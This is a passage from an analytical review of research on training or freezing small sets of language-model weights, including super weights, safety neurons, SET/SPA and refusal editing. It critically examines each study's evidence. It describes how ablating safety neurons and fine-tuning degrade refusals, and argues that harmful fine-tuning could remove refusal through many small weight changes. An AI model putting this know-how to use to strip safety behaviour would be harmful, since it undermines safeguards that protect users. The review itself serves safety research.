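The researchers trained OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B on 2,251 ARC-Easy questions and tested them on 2,376 others. In the main runs they trained only the largest weights, from 100 to 8,192 of them, and froze the rest. In some runs they also trained the eight entries around each of these weights in its matrix.

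| Weights trained | Numbers trained | OLMo-1B accuracy | OLMo-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.65% | 73.3% |
| Largest | 100 | 25.30% | 26.3% |
| Largest | 4,096 | 26.30% | 26.1% |
| Largest | 8,192 | about 25% | about 25% |
| Largest 4,096 and their neighbours | 36,864 | 25.59% | 26.1% |
| Random, in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.18% | |
| Down-projections, with LoRA | 1.31 million | 68.77% | |
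| Attention matrices, with LoRA | 2.1 million (1B), 8.4 million (7B) | 66.88% | 77.3% |

Guessing scores about 25%. Training just 100 weights therefore did as much damage to OLMo-1B as deleting its two super weights, and far more damage to OLMo-7B than deleting two of its four. On Winogrande, where guessing scores 50%, training the 1,000 largest weights of OLMo-1B also lowered its score to about the level of guessing, from 61.6% to 50.7%.

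The random control is a single run on one model, but it scored 38 points higher than the run that trained the same number of large weights, a gap far too large to be chance. The evidence that training random weights improved the model is weaker. When Subramanian and colleagues repeated attention LoRA with ten random seeds, it averaged 62.90% in OLMo-1B and 66.05% in OLMo-7B, which is below the untrained OLMo-7B's accuracy. The single LoRA runs in the table are about nine or ten standard deviations above those averages, so something other than the seed must have differed. The table shows that training random weights doesn't ruin the model, but not whether LoRA works better.

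### Were they super weights?

Almost none of the trained weights can have been super weights, because the published list has only two for OLMo-1B and four for OLMo-7B. The paper is also inconsistent about how the weights were chosen. According to the methods section, the researchers ranked all the weights by size and kept the top 10,000, but the limitations section refers to the published coordinates, which are far too few to make up that number.

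A weight's size is also a poor guide to whether it is a super weight, so the experiments show only that training the largest weights fails, not whether the failure comes from a few super weights among them or from the thousands of others. It would help to do one run that trains only the published super weights and another that trains the 4,096 largest weights without them.

The weights in the random control may also differ from those in the main runs in location as well as size. The random weights were all in down-projections, but only 52 of the model's 100 largest weights were, so the main runs may have trained weights in other matrices too.

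### Coordination and curvature

Subramanian and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to a lack of coordination. LoRA changes a whole matrix at once, but training isolated weights changes each one while the rest of its row and column stays fixed. They argue that this breaks relationships the model learned in pretraining. But training the random weights also left the weights around them fixed, and the model did not collapse.

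They also argue that a few weights cover too little of the space in which fine-tuning works. If the useful changes lie in a random subspace of a model with N weights, training k weights covers on average a fraction k/N of that subspace. Training 8,192 weights in OLMo-1B would cover 0.0006%. The researchers acknowledge that this argument predicts weak learning rather than collapse. The argument doesn't favour dense updates either, because any fixed set of k directions covers the same fraction on average, whether each direction changes one weight or all of them.

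Their argument about curvature is more promising. For a down-projection weight W_rc, which multiplies input x_c and adds to output y_r, the slope and curvature of the loss L are

∂L/∂W_rc = (∂L/∂y_r) · x_c

∂²L/∂W_rc² = (∂²L/∂y_r²) · x_c²

If x_c is M times the usual size, the slope is M times larger and the curvature M² times larger. An optimizer that divided the slope by the curvature would move this weight only 1/M as far as the others, so the move would change the output by a normal amount. AdamW, which Subramanian and colleagues used, instead divides the slope by its own typical size, so it moves every weight by roughly the same amount.

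If AdamW moves two weights by 0.01 each, and their inputs are 1 and 50, the first change alters the output by 0.01 and the second by 0.5. A learning rate that suits ordinary weights can therefore be much too high for a weight with a huge input. When 36,864 weights were trained in OLMo-1B, the training loss rose from 2.00 to 201.92. This is instability rather than overfitting, and a sign that the learning rate was too high.

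The paper draws two conflicting conclusions from this argument. One is that large gradients push the weights too far and cause the collapse. The other is that high curvature keeps updates to the weights small, so there is no need to freeze them. The measurements favour the first, since direct training changed the selected weights by 8% on average and by up to 31%.

The direct evidence for high curvature is weak. The researchers measured it in a different model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, at the top three candidate super weights in each layer. They expected curvature about 100 times that of random weights. The mean ratio was 2.48 and the median was 0.86, so more than half of the candidates had lower curvature than the random weights they were paired with. The researchers attribute this partly to noisy measurements, but they did not confirm that the candidates were super weights.

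### Important weights that train well

A set of weights can be both essential and trainable. In *LIFT the Veil for the Truth*, Liu, Pang and colleagues (2025) approximated each weight matrix with a low-rank matrix that keeps only its strongest patterns. They then trained the "principal weights", which are the original weights at the 5% of positions where the approximation has the largest values.

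Adding a little random noise to the principal weights of Llama-2-7B destroyed its ability to predict text, while the same noise on weights chosen in other ways had little effect. Yet training only these weights gave an average of 84.7% on eight commonsense tests, compared with 83.5% for full fine-tuning and 81.3% for LoRA. Choosing weights by their raw size again worked poorly. The method reselects weights during training, so more than 5% of them may change in total.

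The best weights to train also seem to depend on the training method. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of providing examples to copy. Training only the principal weights can work well with supervised examples, but here it gave the worst results, while training small weights outside that set closely matched full training.

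Reinforcement learning also changes fewer weights. In the models that Zhu and colleagues examined, it left 36 to 92% of them unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 19% for supervised training, although rounding hides many tiny changes. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training only the weights that would have changed anyway produces virtually the same model. This suggests that scattered weights can be trained on their own, but identifying them this way requires doing the full training first. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that supervised training also changes few weights if the examples resemble what the model would already write.

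### Training safety neurons

Zhao and colleagues, the group behind the ICLR 2025 paper on safety-specific neurons, use "neuron" for any row or column of a weight matrix, including those in attention blocks. They score a neuron by how much its layer's output h changes when they set it to zero:

importance = ‖ h without the neuron − h ‖

A safety neuron is one whose importance exceeds a threshold on every harmful prompt in a collection. This rule could also select neurons that matter for all text, so the researchers tested the effect of ablating the selected neurons. Zeroing the safety neurons in Llama-2-7B-chat raised average attack success from 4.2% to 87.2% but lowered MMLU accuracy only from 48.2% to 47.8%. With random neurons zeroed instead, attack success was 6.0%. The safety neurons therefore can't have included the one that carries this model's super weight, since zeroing it would have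 ruined the MMLU score.

The safety neurons hold about 0.5% of the model's parameters, although the paper gives 0.1% in one place. The paper's method, SN-Tune, trains only these neurons, on 50 examples of refusals. The harmfulness score in the table is the average success rate of plain harmful requests and three kinds of attack.

| Model | Harmfulness score | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, instruction-tuned | 93.5 → 3.0 | 53.4% → 55.7% |
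| Llama-3-8B, aligned | 65.5 → 2.0 | 65.2% → 67.3% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 70.8 → 4.5 | 58.6% → 59.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, base | 98.8 → 5.3 | 49.2% → 49.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 100.0 → 13.5 | 70.1% → 69.6% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 100.0 → 13.8 | 68.4% → 69.2% |

These are large improvements from very little training, but the main results don't include a run that trains random neurons or the rate at which the trained models refuse harmless requests. That rate matters because every training example is a refusal.

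Longer training destroyed the models' general ability. After ten passes through the 50 examples, Llama-2-7B scored zero on both harmfulness and capability. A low harmfulness score means little without a test of ability, because a model that can't write anything useful will also score low.

Even at a tenth of the usual learning rate, three passes cut the capability score from about 30 to 6.8. This is odd, because three passes at that rate should normally move the weights less than the single pass that did no harm. Success with these neurons seems to depend heavily on how researchers train them.

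### Choosing weights by their effect on a safety score

Qi and colleagues make the missing comparison with random weights. Their method, SET (Safety Enhancement Tuning), trains the 1% of weights that rank highest on a safety score the researchers devised, which uses the gradient of a judge model's safety rating.

Computing that slope is difficult because a model picks whole tokens, and a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change which token it picks. The researchers therefore replace each chosen token with a blend of all possible tokens that consists almost entirely of one. The blend changes smoothly with the weights, so they can compute how the judge's rating changes with them too. They also have to match the two models' vocabularies, since the judge may number the same token differently.

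They then train the selected weights on refusals for 100 steps. The table shows attack success on HarmBench for three base models, all trained on the same refusals.

| Base model | Before | Random 1% | LoRA | SN-Tune | SET | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.4% | 61.2% | 31.8% | 29.7% | 7.2% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.1% | 46.2% | 23.4% | 21.8% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 32.7% | 18.4% | 17.0% | 5.2% | 4.0% |

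Qi and colleagues report in their abstract (*Findings of ACL*, July 2026) that SET cuts attack success by over 50%. This is true of the relative reductions, which range from 66 to 93% across two test sets and two sets of training data. For Llama-3-8B on HarmBench, however, the rate falls by only 34 to 36 percentage points. The text accompanying a figure also gives somewhat higher attack success rates after SET for what seem to be the same runs (9.1% for Llama and 10.1% for the larger Qwen model), but these are still far below the rates for random weights.

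SN-Tune does much worse in the tests by Qi and colleagues than in its own paper. Qi and colleagues used their own training data, a larger share of weights and a stricter definition of a successful attack, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

The comparison with random weights is more informative because both runs trained the same number of weights. It shows that the model learns to refuse faster when SET's weights are trained. It doesn't show that training other weights couldn't teach the model to refuse, since 100 steps is a short run and SET picks weights for which a small change has a large effect on safety.

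SET's large safety gains are in base models, but Qi and colleagues don't report tests of general ability for those models. They tested mathematics, knowledge and coding in the aligned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, and found almost no loss after applying SET. They also don't report how often models refuse harmless requests after SET.

### Adding refusal by weight arithmetic

*C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) also edits refusal through selected weights, and it measures refusals of harmless requests. The method compares harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic, using a version of integrated gradients to rank components of the MLP blocks' down-projections. It can change only the weights of the top-ranked components, usually less than 5% of the model.

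They train two copies of the model, one to refuse harmful prompts and one to comply, and add a multiple of the difference to the original weights:

new weights = original weights + α × (refusing copy − complying copy)

Subtracting the copies removes changes common to both, such as those from learning the format of the examples. The number α sets the strength of the edit. In Llama-3.2-3B, the edit for crime raised refusals of harmful requests from 25.4% to 80.4% and refusals of harmless ones from 0.6% to 1.8%. With an unrestricted version of weight arithmetic, the model refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate but also refused 37.4% of the harmless ones. However, the restricted edit lowered MMLU accuracy from 61.7% to 55.7%.

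As a control, Kasliwal and colleagues edited the lowest-ranked components instead. The table gives their results for Gemma-3-4B, which originally refused 0.4% of harmless requests.

| Subject | Harmful refused, original | Top-ranked edited: harmful / harmless refused | Lowest-ranked edited: harmful / harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 34.8% | 88.2% / 1.2% | 91.0% / 12.8% |
| Hate | 64.6% | 86.4% / 1.0% | 89.2% / 1.6% |
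| Health | 4.6% | 47.2% / 1.0% | 82.8% / 36.4% |
| Legal | 1.0% | 24.4% / 2.8% | 82.0% / 37.6% |
| Sexual content | 8.0% | 93.8% / 4.6% | 84.6% / 15.4% |

In four of the five subjects, editing the lowest-ranked components produced more refusals of harmful requests than editing the top-ranked ones. Editing the top-ranked components was better mainly because it caused fewer mistaken refusals. Even that advantage is uncertain, because the lowest-ranked edit may have been too strong, and a smaller α might have reduced both kinds of refusal. In Llama-3.2-3B, editing the lowest-ranked components produced fewer refusals in every subject except crime. The results, all from a single seed, suggest that, at least in Gemma, training can produce refusals through components that contributed little to refusal beforehand.

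### Thirteen numbers that change whole layers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained far fewer numbers than any of these methods. But the 13 parameters in the title aren't 13 of the model's own weights. Their method, TinyLoRA, adds a combination of fixed patterns to each matrix and trains only the strengths of the patterns:

W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …) Vᵀ

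U, Σ and V come from the matrix's strongest patterns, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers v, which several matrices can share. A single trained number can change every weight in a matrix, but only in fixed proportions. For example, if the fixed pattern for a 2×2 matrix has rows (2, 1) and (4, 2), setting v to 0.1 changes the four weights by 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2.

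Reinforcement learning that trained just 13 numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of 13 numbers reached 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a reward carries little information but all of it is relevant, while supervised training also makes the model copy incidental details of the examples.

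The headline result may overstate how much new mathematical ability the model gained. Another table in the paper shows that the model scored 88.2% on the same test before training, which leaves a gain of under four points. The researchers suggest that the model already had the knowledge and mainly learned a style, such as writing longer solutions. Across six mathematics tests, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from full training. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models. The researchers did not train refusal in this study.

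TinyLoRA shows that an update needs very few trainable parameters if it can change whole layers. Subramanian and colleagues take this as evidence that coordination across a layer matters, but it doesn't show that changes to scattered weights must fail.

### What could explain the different outcomes

The number of trained weights can't be the main reason for the collapse in OLMo, because OLMo-1B survived training on 4,096 random weights. SET trains about 80 million weights in Llama-3-8B, nearly 20,000 times as many. The weights' importance alone can't be the reason either, because principal weights are essential and still train well.

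The most plausible explanation combines the size of a weight's input with how far training can move the weight. With AdamW, the learning rate times the number of steps gives a rough limit on that movement. The limit was about 0.04 in the OLMo experiments and 0.002 for SET. For SN-Tune, it would be about 0.00005 if the researchers used a similar optimizer and one example per step. The random weights in OLMo had the same limit as the large ones, so a high limit is harmless for ordinary weights, but it could be ruinous for a few weights that multiply huge inputs.

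The selection method probably matters as well. SET selects weights by their effect on the behaviour it trains, while ranking weights by size does not take that behaviour into account. The tasks differ too. Many base models already distinguish harmful from harmless requests and sometimes refuse, so a small change may be enough to strengthen that response. Answering more science questions correctly may require a larger change.

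The published experiments differ in all these ways at once. A direct test would train OLMo-1B to refuse by changing only one of three equal-sized sets of weights: the largest, those that score highest on Qi and colleagues' measure, and a random set. It would repeat this at several learning rates, with and without the two known super weights. If the largest weights could be trained at a low learning rate without the model collapsing, the earlier collapse would be due to the training settings and would not show that important weights can't be trained alone.

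## Freezing safety weights during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning an aligned model for a new task can weaken its refusals, even if the training data contain nothing harmful. The examples train the model to answer and never to decline. If refusal depends on a small set of weights, a developer could try to preserve it by freezing those weights and training the rest. Three groups have tested this, and their results range from almost no protection to almost complete protection.

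### Freezing two-thirds of Llama-2

Wei and colleagues ranked the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat by importance for refusal, as in their pruning experiments. They froze a growing share of the weights, starting with the most important, and fine-tuned the rest on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then counted how many of 100 harmful AdvBench requests the model answered without a refusal phrase.

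| Weights frozen | Attack success, 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

The safety-critical weights in the pruning experiments made up about 3% of the model. Freezing three times that share during fine-tuning had no effect. After training on 100 examples, even freezing two-thirds of the model lowered attack success by only five percentage points, which could be due to chance with 100 test prompts.

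Freezing the safety weights clearly helped only in the runs with 10 examples, where it cut attack success from 53% to 23%. Part of that benefit may have come from slower learning, since two-thirds of the model's weights couldn't change. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen weights would have tested this, but Wei and colleagues don't report such a run.

### How training gets around frozen weights

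Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes through the network that bypass the original safety mechanism. They take the idea from a 2024 study of GPT-2 by Lee and colleagues, in which safety training taught the model to bypass the parts that produce toxic text but left it able to write such text. The explanation is plausible, but Wei and colleagues didn't look for the new routes.

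A frozen weight can also lose its effect without any new route, because its input can still change. Suppose a neuron has frozen incoming weights (1, −1), and a harmful prompt gives it the input (3, 1). The product is 3 − 1 = 2, so the neuron switches on and contributes to refusal. If training changes an earlier layer so that the same prompt gives (1, 1), the product is 0 and the neuron stays off. A later layer could also learn to cancel the neuron's output, again without any change to the neuron's own weights.

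*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* is consistent with this, because its fine-tuned models had probably lost part of the link between recognising harm and refusing.

### Four kinds of unit

Li and Kim (2024) report in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, published at ICLR in 2026, that freezing can work. They argue that when a model already has the knowledge to carry out a harmful request, safety training teaches it only to choose between fulfilling and refusing, along with a few standard ways to refuse. A two-way choice is simple, so a small number of units should be enough.

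To look for these units, they score each MLP neuron, and each corresponding channel in the attention blocks:

importance = (variance of the unit's activation) × (squared length of its outgoing weights)

A unit scores zero if its activation never changes, however large that activation is. Li and Kim give each unit one score on refusals of harmful requests and another on ordinary instructions. They class units as redundant if the two scores add up to a low total. Among the remaining units, safety units are those whose refusal score is furthest above their instruction score, and utility units are those whose refusal score is furthest below it. The rest are mixed, or "complex" in the paper's terms. Li and Kim set the size of each group by removing different numbers of units and testing the model.

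| Units removed from Llama-2-7B-chat | Share of units | Average accuracy | Attack success, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.3% | 18% |
| Safety | 1.3% | 56.9% | 84% |
| Utility | 13.3% | 42.7% | 48% |
| Redundant | 14.8% | 55.5% | 19% |

The safety units pass the usual test for separability, including in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where removing 1.4% of units raised attack success from 29% to 93%. In Llama-2, however, the result depends heavily on whether there is a system prompt. With one, removing the safety units raised attack success only from 3% to 19%.

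Li and Kim label the remaining 70.6% of Llama-2's units "mixed" and conclude that safety and utility are deeply intertwined. But "mixed" covers the units that didn't fit the other categories. They didn't remove these units to check that each one contributes to both safety and utility.

They also sorted the units again after fine-tuning Llama-2 on Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions. About two-thirds of the safety units became mixed units. Li and Kim take this as a sign that the model gains usefulness by converting units that had served safety. Their figures give this only limited support, because almost none of the safety units became utility units. The combined share of safety and mixed units rose from 71.9% to 79.1%, mostly because redundant units became mixed. If the categories measured what a unit contributes to refusal, the fine-tuned model should have refused more reliably than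 before, but it did not.

### How much safety the frozen units saved

Li and Kim froze the safety units together with either a few of the mixed units, equal to 6% of the model, or all of them. They trained both versions twice as long as a model without freezing, so that both fitted the new data at least as well as that model did. The protection therefore can't simply come from learning less. The table shows the share of answers on HEx-PHI that GPT-4 gave the highest of five harmfulness ratings.

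| Model and training data | Before training | Nothing frozen | Safety and 6% mixed frozen | Safety and all mixed frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, GSM8K | 0.3% | 11.5% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Alpaca | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
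| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Alpaca | 18.8% | 70.0% | 58.8% | 54.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 18.8% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 62.8% |

Li and Kim write that freezing about 7.5% of the units preserves safety, but in their experiments it prevented only part of the increase in harmful answers caused by fine-tuning. It prevented roughly half of the increase in Llama-2, and in Mistral 22% with one dataset and 4% with the other. In Llama-3 it prevented 18 to 26%, although they had also frozen the first 12 blocks of that model to save computing power. Freezing all the mixed units as well, which leaves less than a third of Llama-2 trainable, helped more, but all three models still gave more harmful answers than before fine-tuning.

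Which units are frozen may matter less than Li and Kim's paper suggests. The paper compares their method with freezing the safety neurons that Zhao and colleagues' method selects. When both methods froze a similar share of Llama-2, Llama Guard flagged 12.1% of HEx-PHI answers with Li and Kim's units frozen and 12.4% with Zhao and colleagues', a difference of about one answer. The gap was somewhat larger on AdvBench, where 3.0% of answers lacked a refusal phrase with Li and Kim's units frozen and 4.4% with Zhao and colleagues'.

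Li and Kim compare their method with LoRA. They don't compare it with freezing randomly chosen units, which would show how much the selection contributes. After training on Dolly, the model trained with LoRA gave answers with the top harmfulness rating to 27.2% of requests, compared with 18.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Li and Kim conclude that their protection doesn't come just from leaving most of the model alone. But LoRA changes practically every unit in the matrices it is applied to, so the comparison doesn't test this. It does show that training only a few parameters isn't enough to protect the model.

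### Using redundant units for new training

If some units do little, a developer could train only those and leave the rest unchanged. Li and Kim tried this on the base version of Llama-7B. They used Alpaca to train only the 20% of the model they had identified as redundant, again for twice as long as in full training.

| Llama-7B | Helpfulness, first reply (MT-Bench) | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
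| Before training | 1.32 | 9.2% | 32.2% |
| All weights trained | 2.83 | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Only redundant units trained | 3.50 | 13.4% | 33.7% |

Training only the redundant units was enough to teach the model to follow instructions. It also improved at mathematics, but gained less on MMLU than with full training. Li and Kim expect the same to hold for safety training, which they regard as part of general alignment, but they didn't test it. They also didn't train a random 20% of the units for comparison.

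Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to use redundant units much. When Li and Kim compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, about nine in ten of the chat model's safety units had been useful in the base model, and only one in ten had been redundant. Redundant units might still be able to learn refusal if a developer trained only those units.

### Training only the least sensitive weights

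Qi and colleagues had much better results with SPA (Safety Preserving Adaptation). It uses the same ranking as SET, their method for strengthening refusal, but trains only the 10% of weights with the lowest safety scores, whereas SET trains those with the highest. SPA freezes the other 90% of the model, which is far more than anyone would call safety-critical.

The reasoning follows from how the score estimates a change in safety:

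change in safety ≈ sum over all trained weights of (slope of safety for that weight × change in the weight)

If the slope is close to zero for every trained weight, small changes to those weights should barely affect safety. But these are the slopes before training, and they can grow as the weights change.

The researchers tested SPA on the aligned versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps on news classification, medical questions or school mathematics. As a control, they trained a random 10% of the weights. They also tested RSN-Tune, again training 10% of the weights. This method, from Zhao and colleagues, selects safety neurons that don't overlap with neurons for general ability.

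| Weights trained (10% in each case) | Rise in attack success, HarmBench | Rise in attack success, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.8 to 11.4 points | 15.3 to 17.8 points |
| RSN-Tune | 7.7 to 9.9 points | 13.6 to 15.6 points |
| SPA | 0.1 to 1.1 points | 1.7 to 2.0 points |

Qi and colleagues state in their abstract that the loss of safety is within 1%. This is approximately right for HarmBench, but every increase was larger on WildJailbreak, which consists of disguised or convoluted harmful requests.

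Llama-3-8B learned new tasks about as well with SPA as it did with randomly chosen weights frozen. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 71.1% to 78.0% with SPA and to 77.8% with random weights frozen. On news classification, it rose from 78.0% to 90.5% with SPA and to 89.8% with the random weights. SPA therefore didn't protect refusals by preventing the model from learning. Because both runs also trained the same number of weights, this comparison is the best evidence so far that the choice of weights to freeze matters for protecting refusals.

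The judge counted only full compliance as a success, so it could have missed some of the damage. This can't easily explain SPA's advantage, since the same judge recorded large increases in the control runs.

### Why the tests disagree

Li and Kim attribute their better result partly to freezing whole neurons and channels, whereas Wei and colleagues froze individual weights. From this, Li and Kim conclude that the neuron is the basic unit of safety. SPA counts against their explanation, because it also selects individual weights and kept refusals almost intact.

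How much fine-tuning weakened refusals in each experiment explains more of the difference between the results. Without any freezing, training on 100 Alpaca examples raised attack success on AdvBench to 94% in Wei and colleagues' test, while training on the whole dataset of 52,000 examples raised it to only 5.3% in Li and Kim's. Both groups used Llama-2-7B-chat and measured attack success by looking for refusal phrases, so they must have trained or prompted the model very differently. Freezing looks more effective when training barely weakens refusals. Li and Kim present the contrast between 50 examples and the full dataset as proof that their method is more robust, but showing that would require testing their frozen units under Wei and colleagues' training conditions.

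The training data differ too. Alpaca and Dolly teach a model to carry out many kinds of instructions, which is close to the behaviour that refusal has to override. SPA's data, news classification and school mathematics, are narrower. In Llama-2, GSM8K damaged safety less than Alpaca or Dolly did, so SPA may have had an easier test. But SPA's data did harm safety, since training random weights on them worsened the HarmBench result by about ten points.

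The share of frozen weights can't explain SPA's success, because its random control also froze 90% of the model. The score probably explains part of it, but Qi and colleagues didn't try Wei and colleagues' older score in their freezing experiment, so it is unclear whether the older score would have worked as well.

### Accidents and deliberate attacks

None of these freezing experiments used harmful training examples. Li and Kim call their fine-tuning an attack, but the data are ordinary instructions, so the results are about losing safety by accident. Someone trying to remove refusals would train the model on harmful answers, and a method that protects safety during ordinary fine-tuning may not protect it then.

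The formula behind SPA suggests why. Suppose a million trained weights can each move a safety score up or down by 0.000001. If harmless training pushes them in directions unrelated to safety, most of the effects cancel and the score changes by about 0.001. If harmful training pushes every weight in the direction that lowers safety, the score falls by 1. Harmful training can therefore remove refusal by changing many weights that are individually unimportant. Real harmless training isn't completely unrelated to safety, as the control runs show, but the difference between the two cases should still be large.

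Freezing also depends on who controls the training. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers can keep chosen weights fixed, but anyone who has downloaded a model can train all of its weights. If the company's customers mean no harm, SPA looks promising, at least for short training runs on narrow tasks. The company would still need to screen the training data for harmful examples and test refusals afterwards.

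Freezing can at best preserve the refusals a model already has. In Llama-2-7B-chat, one attack that adds optimised text to a prompt worked on 33% of requests before fine-tuning. Li and Kim found that it worked on 53% after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, and on 40% when they froze the safety units and some mixed units during the same training.

### Spreading refusal across more neurons

Some researchers train the model to depend less on a small set of safety neurons instead of protecting those neurons. *Mask2Shield* (2026) identifies the MLP neurons most associated with safety and switches them off while the model processes harmful prompts in training. The model still has to refuse, so the training must strengthen refusal through other parameters. The neurons stay on for harmless prompts, and the model learns to reproduce its earlier answers to them, which is meant to keep it useful.

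*NeuronGuard* (2026) repeats the search during training so that it suppresses the neurons that matter at that point. In each layer, it trains a classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts and selects the neurons with the largest classifier weights. Like unit C in the invented three-unit network, these neurons can predict harm without causing refusal, so the method may sometimes suppress the wrong ones.

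*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested training designed to make refusal more redundant by removing safety neurons from four models before and after the training. In Llama-3-8B, the most robust of the original models, attack success reached 88% after accuracy had fallen by 13%. In the retrained version, attack success still reached 78%, but only after accuracy had fallen by almost 25%.

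Refusal can be hard to remove by ablation and still be vulnerable to fine-tuning. In the invented network that refuses when ten units add up to more than 7.5, adding ten more units of the same kind would force an attacker to remove 13 units instead of three. But fine-tuning could still end refusal by raising the threshold.
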